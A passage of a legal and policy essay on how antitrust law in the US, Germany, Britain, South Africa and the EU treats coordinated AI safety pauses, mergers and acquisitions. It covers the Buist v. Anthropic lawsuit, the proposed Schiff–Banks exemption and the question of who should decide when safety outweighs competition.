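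Theft here includes "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that because of antitrust law, its members have been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and have not discussed how to counter it. So the bill is partly about protecting an American lead. A joint delay could also help protect that lead. If several companies had similar models and only one limited access, a Chinese laboratory could copy a rival's model instead.

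Under the bill, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to deal with a listed risk. It would need internal controls to stop its staff from using what they learned for other purposes, and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could go to court to stop a delay that was reasonably likely to increase the risks, even if the companies meant well.

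The Just Security article, whose writers helped develop an earlier version of the proposal and support the bill, says these rules would make abuse very unlikely. That may be right, but the rules might also make companies reluctant to use the protection. A delay usually benefits somebody commercially, if only by giving engineers time to fix ordinary faults, and a plaintiff could use that benefit to dispute the "exclusive purpose". The companies would then have to defend their motives in the sort of lawsuit they want to avoid. The bill also requires only notice, whereas South Africa's export exemption requires the authority to confirm an agreement first.

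Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. It had not become law by 18 September, when customers sued the companies, so the customers could still point out that Congress had enacted no exemption.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California six days after Amodei's essay. They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and ask for an injunction and triple damages. Stan notes that their complaint cites no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to Huamani, the plaintiffs trace the start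 of the agreement to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement that employees signed in July. The court appears to have issued no reported ruling by early December 2026.

The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove that anyone agreed to slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, because rivals can behave alike without one. An executive who praises an essay may not have promised anything. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it confirms joint work, but companies can develop common safety tests without any of them slowing down. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something, but nobody can observe how good ChatGPT or Claude would have been without the alleged pact.

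If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, good motives may not protect the companies. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and the Supreme Court's decision in the 1978 engineers' case means they do not need to.

The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver as evidence. They argue that Amodei's raising the antitrust problem shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's choice not to wait shows intent. A German company doesn't run this risk when it applies for ministerial authorisation, because applying is the lawful first step. In the United States, no official has a general power to grant what Amodei asked for, and the more openly executives discuss the legal problem, the more material they give plaintiffs. The plaintiffs do accept that companies may ask Congress for an exemption.

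### A six-month pause

Suppose three developers that sell their models worldwide sign a contract. If an outside auditor finds that any of their models could help someone make a biological weapon, all three will stop training new models for six months. The auditor will inspect their data centres to check that they have stopped.

A pause with features such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties is a better design than a vague promise, but it exposes the companies to more legal risk. As Felstead points out, the features that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

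In Germany the contract would come under section 1 of the GWB and Article 101 of the EU treaty, which expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission applied those words to Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler, which had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million but did not fine Daimler, because Daimler had reported the cartel. The AI developers' agreement would also limit technical development, though it would hold back a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protected it.

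The German minister lost the power to permit such a contract in 2005. The developers could still ask the Bundeskartellamt to decide under section 32c that it sees no grounds to act. But it would consider only competition, and it aims to answer within six months, which is as long as the pause.

In Britain the pause would break the Chapter I prohibition of the *Competition Act 1998*, but a minister could exempt it with an exclusion order under paragraph 7 of Schedule 3. Lost football revenue can count as an exceptional and compelling reason of public policy, so a model that helps people make biological weapons surely can too. The order could name the test and the auditor, limit the exemption to six months and forbid any discussion of prices.

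South Africa automatically bans agreements between rivals that fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. A pause does not obviously do any of these things, so the authorities would probably ask whether it substantially lessened competition and, if so, whether some pro-competitive gain outweighed the harm. The safety of people who are not customers would count for little. The minister could avoid this question by issuing a block exemption under section 10, as was done for healthcare in 2020.

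The Schiff–Banks bill would cover the same pause in the United States, because its list includes biological weapons and the companies plan a joint delay. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before pausing.

### A merger to end a race

Two of four leading laboratories might want to merge because each is cutting its safety tests short to beat the other. The Assist Clause in OpenAI's charter covers a similar situation, in which OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it. OpenAI says a typical trigger would be that the project has a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Felstead explains that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but that helping the other project would presumably need that project's consent, which would create an agreement that may restrict output. A full merger would fall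 under merger control instead of cartel law.

In Germany, the Bundeskartellamt would first have to prohibit the merger. The companies could then apply for permission under section 42, whose "overriding public interest" test is broad enough to include AI safety. They would have to show that the merger would make AI safer and that no method less harmful to competition would do. A six-month pause would be an obvious alternative, but the companies could answer that the law forbids it. That answer has some merit, though it is odd to justify a permanent merger on the grounds that a temporary pause is illegal.

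The claim that the merger makes AI safer would be harder to support. Two rivals would remain, so the race would continue. The merged company would also have more computing power and more researchers than either company had before, so it might develop AI faster. The claim would be plausible only if the merging companies were far ahead of everyone else, but the harm to competition would then be greatest.

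A British minister could clear a merger of AI companies on safety grounds only after adding AI safety to section 58 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, as the government did with financial stability for Lloyds–HBOS. Section 31 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* might offer another route, but that Act deals with risks that an acquisition creates, whereas the danger here comes from the existing race between AI companies. A minister might also see the merger itself as a security risk, since the minister who referred Nvidia's bid for Arm worried that less competition would make chips less secure.

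Safety isn't among the public-interest grounds in section 12A of South Africa's Competition Act, so the companies would probably offer jobs, investment and shares for workers instead. They might well get approval that way, but for reasons unrelated to the AI race.

### A buyer who would dismantle the safety work

In a final hypothetical case, a company with no AI business wants to buy an AI laboratory, so the purchase would not remove a competitor. The buyer plans to dismiss the laboratory's safety researchers and release new models without testing them for dangerous abilities.

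German competition law could not stop the purchase, but the country's foreign trade rules could if the buyer came from outside the EU. Since 2021 the economics ministry has been able to review purchases of stakes of 20% or more in certain AI developers and block those likely to impair public order or security. These rules concern foreign control, so they would not apply to a buyer from Munich with the same plan.

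Britain's 2021 Act applies to British buyers too. The minister could call in a purchase for review and require the buyer to keep testing models and let officials check the results.

But the minister would have to find out about the plan in time. A buyer is unlikely to mention it in the notification, and once the minister has cleared a notified deal, the case normally stays closed. The minister can reopen it if the buyer gave false or misleading information, so it would be worth asking the buyer directly what will happen to the safety team. If nobody notified the deal, the minister has six months to act after learning of it, normally within five years of completion.

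In South Africa, the authorities could use the employment ground, because safety researchers are employees. A three-year ban on job cuts would keep them on the payroll, but it would not stop the new owner from moving them to other work, such as advertising. The "sector or region" ground might allow a condition about safety testing, though the Appeal Court's narrow reading of the list of public-interest grounds makes this doubtful. Parliament passed a separate national-security review of foreign buyers in 2018, but years later the president had still not brought it into force.

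| | Germany | Britain | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three developers pause for six months** | No power: section 42 covers only mergers | Could work: exclusion order under the Competition Act | Could probably work: block exemption under section 10 |
| **Two laboratories merge to end a race** | Could work under section 42, but not if the EU has jurisdiction | Power exists but lacks a safety ground; the minister can add one with Parliament's approval | Power exists but lacks a safety ground; Parliament would have to add one |
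| **A buyer plans to dismantle safety work** | No power under competition law; foreign trade rules could work against non-EU buyers | Could work: National Security and Investment Act | Power exists but lacks a safety ground; conditions could protect jobs |

### Where a national permission stops

EU law would override several of the German results. The European Commission reviews a merger if, for example, the companies have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU turnover above €250 million. A merger of two leading AI developers would very likely qualify. The German minister could then not permit the merger unless the Commission referred the case to Germany. The Commission has no public-interest override of its own.

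Member states keep a limited right to block such a merger or attach conditions. Article 21 of the EU Merger Regulation recognises three interests: public security, media plurality and the prudential rules that keep banks and insurers sound. A government that wants to protect any other interest must first ask the Commission, which has 25 working days to answer. The measures must also comply with the rest of EU law. In 2022 the Commission found that Hungary had broken these rules when it vetoed an Austrian insurer's purchase of a Dutch company's Hungarian business. AI safety would fit best under public security, so Germany might still stop the careless buyer after the Commission had cleared the deal. But it could not use Article 21 to permit a merger that the Commission had prohibited.

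The EU cartel prohibition leaves even less room for such agreements. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that some restrictions fall outside Article 101 if companies or professions need them to pursue a legitimate aim. But in the *Superleague* case in 2023, the court held that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A contract to stop developing products could fall into that category. The Commission can issue an informal comfort letter, as it did in April 2020 when it told drug makers that they could coordinate supplies of scarce hospital medicines, but national courts don't have to follow it.

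A British exclusion order would not bind the European Commission or a court in California. Companies have tried to rely on one country's permission in another before. London reinsurers accused of conspiring to restrict the insurance available to Americans argued that British law allowed their conduct. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court found no conflict between the two countries' laws, because British law did not require that conduct. The European Court of Justice had rejected a similar argument from American wood pulp exporters in 1988, because the US statute they relied on exempted export cartels but did not require them.

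Companies are better protected from antitrust suits abroad when a government has required their conduct. In 2021 a US appeals court dismissed a case against Chinese vitamin C makers because it found that Chinese law had required them to fix prices. The three pausing developers could not use this argument if a minister had only permitted their contract. The companies can't stop training a model for Britain alone, so one country's refusal could undo the whole pause.

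### Felstead's proposals and the duty to stop

Felstead has suggested several ways to allow safety cooperation under US law. The quickest is new guidance. Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaborations between competitors, with "safety zones" for cases such as companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, or joint research that had at least three independent rivals. These zones would not help the leading AI developers, because a useful pause has to include most of them. Felstead therefore wants guidelines with an express safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least an assurance that the agencies will apply the rule of reason.

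The agencies may be willing to issue guidance. ProMarket reports that they opened a public inquiry into competitor collaborations in February 2026. Ferguson, though skeptical of the AI companies, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit.

A developer could also ask the Justice Department for a business review. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. It replied quickly to medical suppliers during the pandemic. A favourable reply doesn't rule out a later case. Felstead suspects that developers have not asked because a refusal to answer would increase the uncertainty and might lead to an investigation.

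A more ambitious option is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under the Act, courts judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason instead of treating them as automatically illegal, and companies that notify the government face actual instead of triple damages. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, but Felstead would add an exception for pauses demonstrably linked to reducing risk and agreed through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

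This would lower the stakes for the companies but might not win them the case. The statute tells courts to consider factors "affecting competition", and the engineers' case suggests that public safety is not one of them. A judge applying the rule of reason could find that the pause reduced competition and be unable to count its safety benefits in the companies' favour. An exemption avoids this problem because the court doesn't have to weigh benefits against harms. Felstead sees considerable merit in an exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The 2025 draft he discusses covered information and assistance, and Schiff and Banks added coordinated delays.

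He also names section 708 of the Defense Production Act as a subject for further work. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help national defence, and gives those companies a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 for an agreement on medical supplies. Section 708 is probably the closest thing in US law to a British exclusion order, but a president who sees a conspiracy behind the calls for limits is unlikely to use it.

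Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute obliging developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. This would require no exemption, because each developer would be obeying the law and none would have to agree with a rival. Amodei made a related proposal in June, calling for mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Felstead thought Congress was the least likely source of help in the near term.

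Unlike permission, a legal duty to slow down would bind developers that refused to sign an agreement, so the others would have less reason to fear losing ground. An American company that stopped training because American law required it would also not need a British exclusion order or a South African exemption. Companies would still break the law if they used the slowdown to agree on prices or divide up customers.

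The duty would not bind laboratories outside the country's jurisdiction. Anthropic wrote in its June essay that a credible pause needs well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others have stopped. Several governments would therefore have to pass matching laws and admit each other's inspectors. That would be very hard to negotiate, but antitrust law would not prevent it.

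## Who should decide that safety outweighs competition, and under what limits?

An elected minister should decide, using published findings from a specialist AI body on the danger and from the competition authority on the harm to customers. A court should be able to review the decision within weeks. Limits on the minister matter at least as much as choosing a minister over a regulator. Whether a pause does more good than harm depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure well, and the companies asking for permission would supply most of the evidence on both. Ministers have also misjudged overrides before. A Dutch court annulled one after the merging companies had combined, and the European Commission is challenging the law behind another in Spain.

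### Four possible deciders

| | Knowledge of AI dangers | Independence | Speed | Democratic responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minister** | Little; relies on advisers | Weak | Days or weeks | Direct |
| **Competition authority** | Little | Strong | Months | Indirect |
| **Specialist AI body** | The best available | Depends on its funding and staff | Days or weeks, if it already tests the models | Indirect |
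| **Court** | Little; hears experts from each side | Strongest | Often years; weeks in an urgent case | None |

Peter Mandelson cleared the Lloyds–HBOS merger in about six weeks, but only after his colleagues had publicly promised the result. In Germany, Sigmar Gabriel's talks with the head of EDEKA gave judges grounds to suspect bias. South Africa's Competition Tribunal heard witnesses and gave full reasons in Vodacom/Maziv, almost three years after Vodacom announced the deal.

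The argument for letting a minister decide is that the decision requires a value judgment, and voters should be able to remove whoever makes it. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon, but their expertise can't determine how much delay to useful products the public should accept to reduce that risk.

A minister can't judge the danger alone, though, and neither can a competition authority. A specialist body could, but many of its staff would come from the few companies it oversees and might hope to return to them. Zephyr Teachout, an American law professor, objects to this kind of body in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), listing an AI-only regulator and immunity from collusion law among several industry requests that would "untether AI regulation from the law". A competition authority knows little about AI, but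 it deals with hundreds of industries and depends on none of them, which is a good reason to give it a separate say in the decision.

Courts are better suited to reviewing a decision to put safety first than to making it, since they have to wait for someone to bring a case. In the United States, judges would nevertheless decide by default, probably years after a pause and in a suit for damages. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argued that the country has no time to wait for such a case and pointed to industries that write their own rules under public supervision. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, which regulates American brokers through a code the industry developed. AI developers could similarly draft the tests that trigger a pause, because they know the technology best. But a public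 body would have to approve the tests, or the largest developers could write them to suit themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose three developers want to pause training for six months. The competition authority estimates that customers would lose $10 billion, mostly from waiting longer for better models. The developers fear a catastrophe that would do $5 trillion of damage. Let *p* be the chance of that catastrophe without the pause, and *r* the share of the chance that the pause would remove. The expected benefit of the pause is then:

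*p* × *r* × $5 trillion

The pause is worth its cost if its expected benefit exceeds $10 billion, which requires *p* × *r* to be greater than 0.2%. The table gives the expected benefit for a range of assumptions.

| Chance of catastrophe without the pause | Pause removes 5% of it | Pause removes 20% of it | Pause removes 50% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | $0.25 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
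| **1%** | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| **10%** | $25 billion | $100 billion | $250 billion |

The largest figure is a thousand times the smallest, and informed people could defend any of them. If developers put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and expect the pause to cut it by 40%, the expected benefit is $60 billion, six times the cost. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.3% and the cut at 10% gets $1.5 billion, and would reject the pause. There is no record of past catastrophes of this kind to show whose estimate is closer to the truth.

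The authority can check the $10 billion against prices and subscriber numbers. The other two figures depend on what the unreleased models can do, how soon more dangerous ones will follow and what the developers would do with six extra months. The companies hold most of that information. Doubling *r* doubles the benefit, and an applicant can double *r* by being slightly more optimistic about its own safety research. Even honest companies apply for a pause because they already believe in it, so the forecasts a minister receives will tend to be high, as they were for German mergers.

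The pause could even increase the total risk. If it gave a careless fourth developer time to catch up, the risk from that developer might rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. Even if the pause also cut the risk from the three participants from 1% to 0.8%, the total would rise from 1.1% to 1.2%. An application that covers only the participants' own models would not show this increase.

As a partial remedy, the minister can ask experts whether the pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 500, the break-even point, rather than ask them for the chance itself. Two experts who put the chance at 2% and 20% disagree tenfold, but if both think the pause would remove a fifth of it, both should support the pause. The remedy fails when their estimates of the reduction fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, which is likely in the hardest cases.

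If the developers fear human extinction and value the loss at a thousand times $5 trillion, the break-even point drops to two in a million, and almost any restriction would pass, even a permanent one. A minister relying only on this calculation could not justify refusing anyone who described a large enough disaster, so the law also needs a factual test.

### Objections to a safety exemption

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". They still support some cooperation, and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption could let the leading developers spend less on competing, keep their market positions and gain a say in the rules that newcomers must follow. Even a company that sincerely fears its own technology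 can prefer terms that protect its position.

A minister can't read applicants' motives but can test them through the terms of an exemption. The minister could require applicants to stop work where they lead as well as where they are behind, hold their prices for the length of the pause, and let smaller developers join free of charge. A company that accepts terms that lose it money is more believable than one that asks for a general exemption. These terms don't eliminate the problem, because the leader may still gain from a pause if it would otherwise be overtaken.

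The U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey of November 2026 contains two other objections: that accepting one non-competition goal would lead to accepting many more, and that competition agencies lack the expertise to weigh them. Britain's experience partly supports the first objection, because its list of merger grounds has grown since 2003. But Parliament had to approve each addition, so the growth has been slow and visible. One respondent instead wanted an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, arguing that going without would itself be a "slippery slope".

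The objection about expertise is a sound reason to keep the competition agency out of the safety assessment. It has less force against a minister who takes advice on competition and safety from different bodies.

According to the Chamber, the most common view was that Congress should pass no exemption but that agency guidance would help. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber gives no counts, so they show the range of expert opinion better than how common each view was. One respondent preferred guidance because an agency can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. That flexibility also makes guidance less useful to companies, since the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in 2024. Another respondent called for regulation in advance instead of a new exemption or reliance on the companies' incentives.

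The opposing argument is that fear of lawsuits stops companies from doing useful and lawful things. The Mercatus Center warned the US agencies that ambiguous guidance discourages efficient cooperation, and listed safety testing among the kinds of cooperation that need more certainty. Felstead points to the 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies tested only models they had already released, perhaps because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. This motive is a guess, and commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well. Anthropic has said, however, that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can collaborate on safety standards.

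Companies in the US were once reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission responded with a joint statement that sharing this information was highly unlikely to reduce competition. Brookings suggests doing the same for AI safety. But the 2014 statement distinguished technical information about threats from companies' plans for prices and output, and Brookings also says safety cooperation should leave output alone. Because a coordinated pause is a plan for output, the precedent supports clearer guidance for joint testing and warnings about dangerous models, but not for a pause.

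The companies may be overestimating the legal risk of joint testing, and guidance could correct that. They are probably right to fear the legal risk of a pause. If legislators want to allow such pauses before they are ready to require them, they will have to write a limited exception into statute.

### Open and closed lists of grounds

An open list of public-interest grounds lets a minister respond to a danger that legislators didn't foresee, but also find a reason for almost any decision, as critics think happened in Spain in 2025.

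The Spanish bank BBVA wanted to take over a smaller bank, Banco Sabadell. On 30 April 2025 Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, approved the deal after BBVA made commitments that the authority considered sufficient to protect competition (CNMC, 2025). These included keeping branches in certain municipalities and maintaining credit for small businesses. The economics minister then passed the case to the cabinet, which may consider general-interest criteria other than competition.

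On 24 June the cabinet added a condition. For three years the two banks would have to keep separate legal identities and assets and make their own decisions on lending, staff and branches. The Government of Spain (2025) based this on five criteria:

- the aims of sector regulation, especially finance for small and medium-sized businesses
- protection of workers
- balance between regions
- social policy, including the banks' charitable foundations and affordable housing
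- research and technological development

The cabinet had no power to prohibit the takeover. But a bank that can't combine branches, staff or lending loses most of the savings from buying another bank, at least temporarily. Addleshaw Goddard's *The BBVA/Sabadell Case* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reports that some lawyers thought the condition might have the same effect as a prohibition. Critics also doubted that the government had given enough evidence for the five criteria. In the only earlier case under the current law, a 2012 merger of two television companies, the cabinet had instead relaxed the authority's conditions.

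The European Commission opened proceedings against Spain on 17 July 2025. Agence Europe's *BBVA’s takeover of Banco Sabadell* reports that the Commission objected to the government's "unfettered powers" over bank mergers, which it said encroached on the role of the European Central Bank and national supervisors. The Commission also cited the free movement of capital and the freedom to establish a business in another member state. The bid later failed because too few Sabadell shareholders accepted it, so nobody learned how the condition would have worked.

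The Commission continued the case anyway. In June 2026 it sent Spain a second letter with a two-month deadline to respond, after which it could refer the case to the EU's highest court, according to Reuters' *EU calls on Spain to comply with bloc's banking regulations*. Spain had maintained that its rules complied with EU law, but said it was now working on changes that would recognise the supervisors' exclusive role. A broad power can look harmless for years because nobody has used it aggressively. Spain's laws had been in force for more than a decade, and the Catalan newspaper Ara reports that the Commission took notice only after a citizen complained, two days after BBVA announced its bid.

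"AI safety" would be too broad a ground for overriding competition law, because it could cover weapons, biased hiring software and chatbots that upset teenagers. A better ground would name particular harms, as the Schiff–Banks bill does, and leave the rest to ordinary regulation. A new danger may not fit any of the named harms, so the legislature could let a minister add to the list in an emergency, as Britain did for Lloyds–HBOS, provided that the addition expires after a year unless legislators vote to keep it.

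Spain's case also suggests that if the law doesn't let a minister prohibit a deal, it shouldn't let the minister impose conditions that defeat the deal's purpose. Otherwise the minister can in effect prohibit the deal without the duties that would normally come with that power.

### Proof of a danger that has never occurred

If the law required catastrophe to be more likely than not, a minister could never act on a 1% chance of one, however terrible the outcome. The test in Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 would be too easy to meet if applied to AI, because the minister has to find only that a risk probably exists, which is true of almost every advanced model.

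The law could require proof of two narrower facts. First, independent testers would have to reproduce a result showing that a model, or one the developers are about to train, has a specified dangerous ability, such as guiding an untrained person through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Second, the applicants would have to show how they will use the pause. If they plan to build and test a particular safeguard, experts can judge whether six months is enough. If they can't name any work the pause would make possible, there is little reason to expect it to reduce the danger.

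If the law requires a test result, a feared disaster can't justify suspending competition by its size alone, however large it is. But nobody has devised a good test for every danger, and some evidence of a model's abilities may appear only after its developer has trained it, so a law that requires proof will sometimes act too late. That seems acceptable for permission to suspend competition, because any developer that merely suspects a danger can still stop work by itself.

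Applicants should also have to show that no plan less restrictive of competition would work, because companies tend to ask for more freedom than they need. If the danger comes from one model's knowledge of biology, the developers might share a method for removing that knowledge and keep competing on everything else. They might also pause only training runs above a certain size. This requirement causes delay, because someone can always think of another alternative to investigate. The specialist body could reduce the delay by publishing a list of the main options before any emergency and comparing each application with it.

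### Advice, reasons and the Dutch postal merger

The Dutch competition act allows a minister to license a merger that the competition authority has refused, if important reasons of general interest outweigh the harm to competition. Nobody had used this power until PostNL, the main Dutch postal company, wanted to buy Sandd, its largest competitor in mail delivery.

The authority, ACM, refused to license the merger in 2019. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, ACM projected that PostNL could raise business mail prices by 30 to 40% without competition from Sandd. ACM also concluded that a refusal would not threaten the universal postal service, the basic delivery that the law guarantees to everyone. Taylor Wessing (2022), another law firm, reports that the state secretary for economic affairs then licensed the merger mainly because she thought the continuity of postal services was at stake.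 She and ACM disagreed about the factual question of whether the service was in danger, as well as about what mattered more.

A Rotterdam court annulled the licence in June 2020. It found that the government had not properly prepared or justified the decision, as Dutch News' *Rotterdam court tears up PostNL Sandd merger permit* (2020) reports. In April 2021 the state secretary issued a decision with fuller reasons, which the appeals tribunal also considered. Even with these fuller reasons before it, the tribunal held in June 2022 that the minister should not have granted the licence, according to a letter to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications.

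Published advice makes this kind of disagreement visible before the minister decides. In AI, however, a full report on a dangerous model might help somebody misuse it. The specialist body could publish its conclusion, its level of confidence and the general type of test, and give the details only to the minister, the court and a parliamentary committee. When the advice is published matters as much as what it contains. In August 2026, Crónica Central's *El Consejo de Transparencia insta al Gobierno a publicar el informe de* (2026) reported that Spain's transparency council had told the economy ministry to release the state lawyers' report behind the BBVA condition. The Spanish cabinet had acted more than a year earlier, and the bid had already failed.

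A minister who departs from the advice should have to give reasons, as in Germany since 2017. This adds a few days and gives opponents material for an appeal. The duty would work better if it separated facts from values. If the specialist body puts a risk at 1%, the minister could reasonably say that 1% is intolerable, or that the public should accept it. But the minister should not be able to treat the risk as 10% without new evidence that the body has had a chance to examine. This rule would prevent a minister from changing the forecast to fit the decision, although officials would still argue over some borderline cases because estimating risk always involves judgement.

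### Ending and policing a pause

An end date reduces the risk that a temporary danger will be used to justify permanent protection. However, developers may prepare to resume at full speed on that date, even if the danger is unresolved. The law could limit each permission to six months and require a new application with new test results for any extension. If the pause goes beyond a year, the extension could also require a vote of the legislature.

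Spain's arrangement was weaker because the banks themselves supplied the progress report and plan that the cabinet would read before deciding whether to extend its three-year condition by two years. BBVA would have wanted the restriction to end, so it had a reason to present the results favourably. AI developers under a pause might want an extension for commercial reasons, and could shape their reports to get it. The specialist body should therefore write the report.

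Monitoring is expensive and intrusive, and it has to detect both secret training and secret coordination on prices. Inspectors would need access to data centres and to records of what the chips are doing, because from the outside, a data centre running a model for customers can look much like one training a new model. They would also learn secrets that rivals would pay for, so the law would have to strictly limit where they could work next. German law forbids such continuous supervision after a merger, but a pause can't work without it. If the specialist body can't explain how it would detect a breach, the minister should refuse permission.

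### Appeals before it is too late

All the companies in a pause want the permission, so none of them will challenge it. The law should let customers and excluded developers challenge it instead. Two small postal companies brought the case against the PostNL licence, and without them a decision that two courts found unlawful would have stood. Allowing these challenges causes delay and creates a risk that a competitor will sue only to be paid to withdraw, which is roughly how the German case over E.ON ended. The court could reduce that risk by continuing to a ruling even if the challenger settles.

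Third-party appeals did little for Dutch customers, however. PostNL completed the purchase soon after it got the licence, and the Rotterdam judges already doubted whether anyone could undo it. When the appeals tribunal ruled, PostNL (2022) said the merger could not be reversed. It had dismantled Sandd's network and buildings, and Sandd's employees had moved to PostNL or found other work. The ruling also ended the conditions attached to the licence. PostNL said it would keep to them anyway, but they were no longer legally binding.

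When a minister's permission should take effect depends on what it allows. Two laboratories allowed to merge should have to stay separate until a court has ruled, because judges can't easily recreate a company whose researchers and models have gone elsewhere. A pause in training should start at once, with a court hearing within about a month. If the judges find the permission unlawful, they can end the pause, and the developers can resume training after losing a few weeks.
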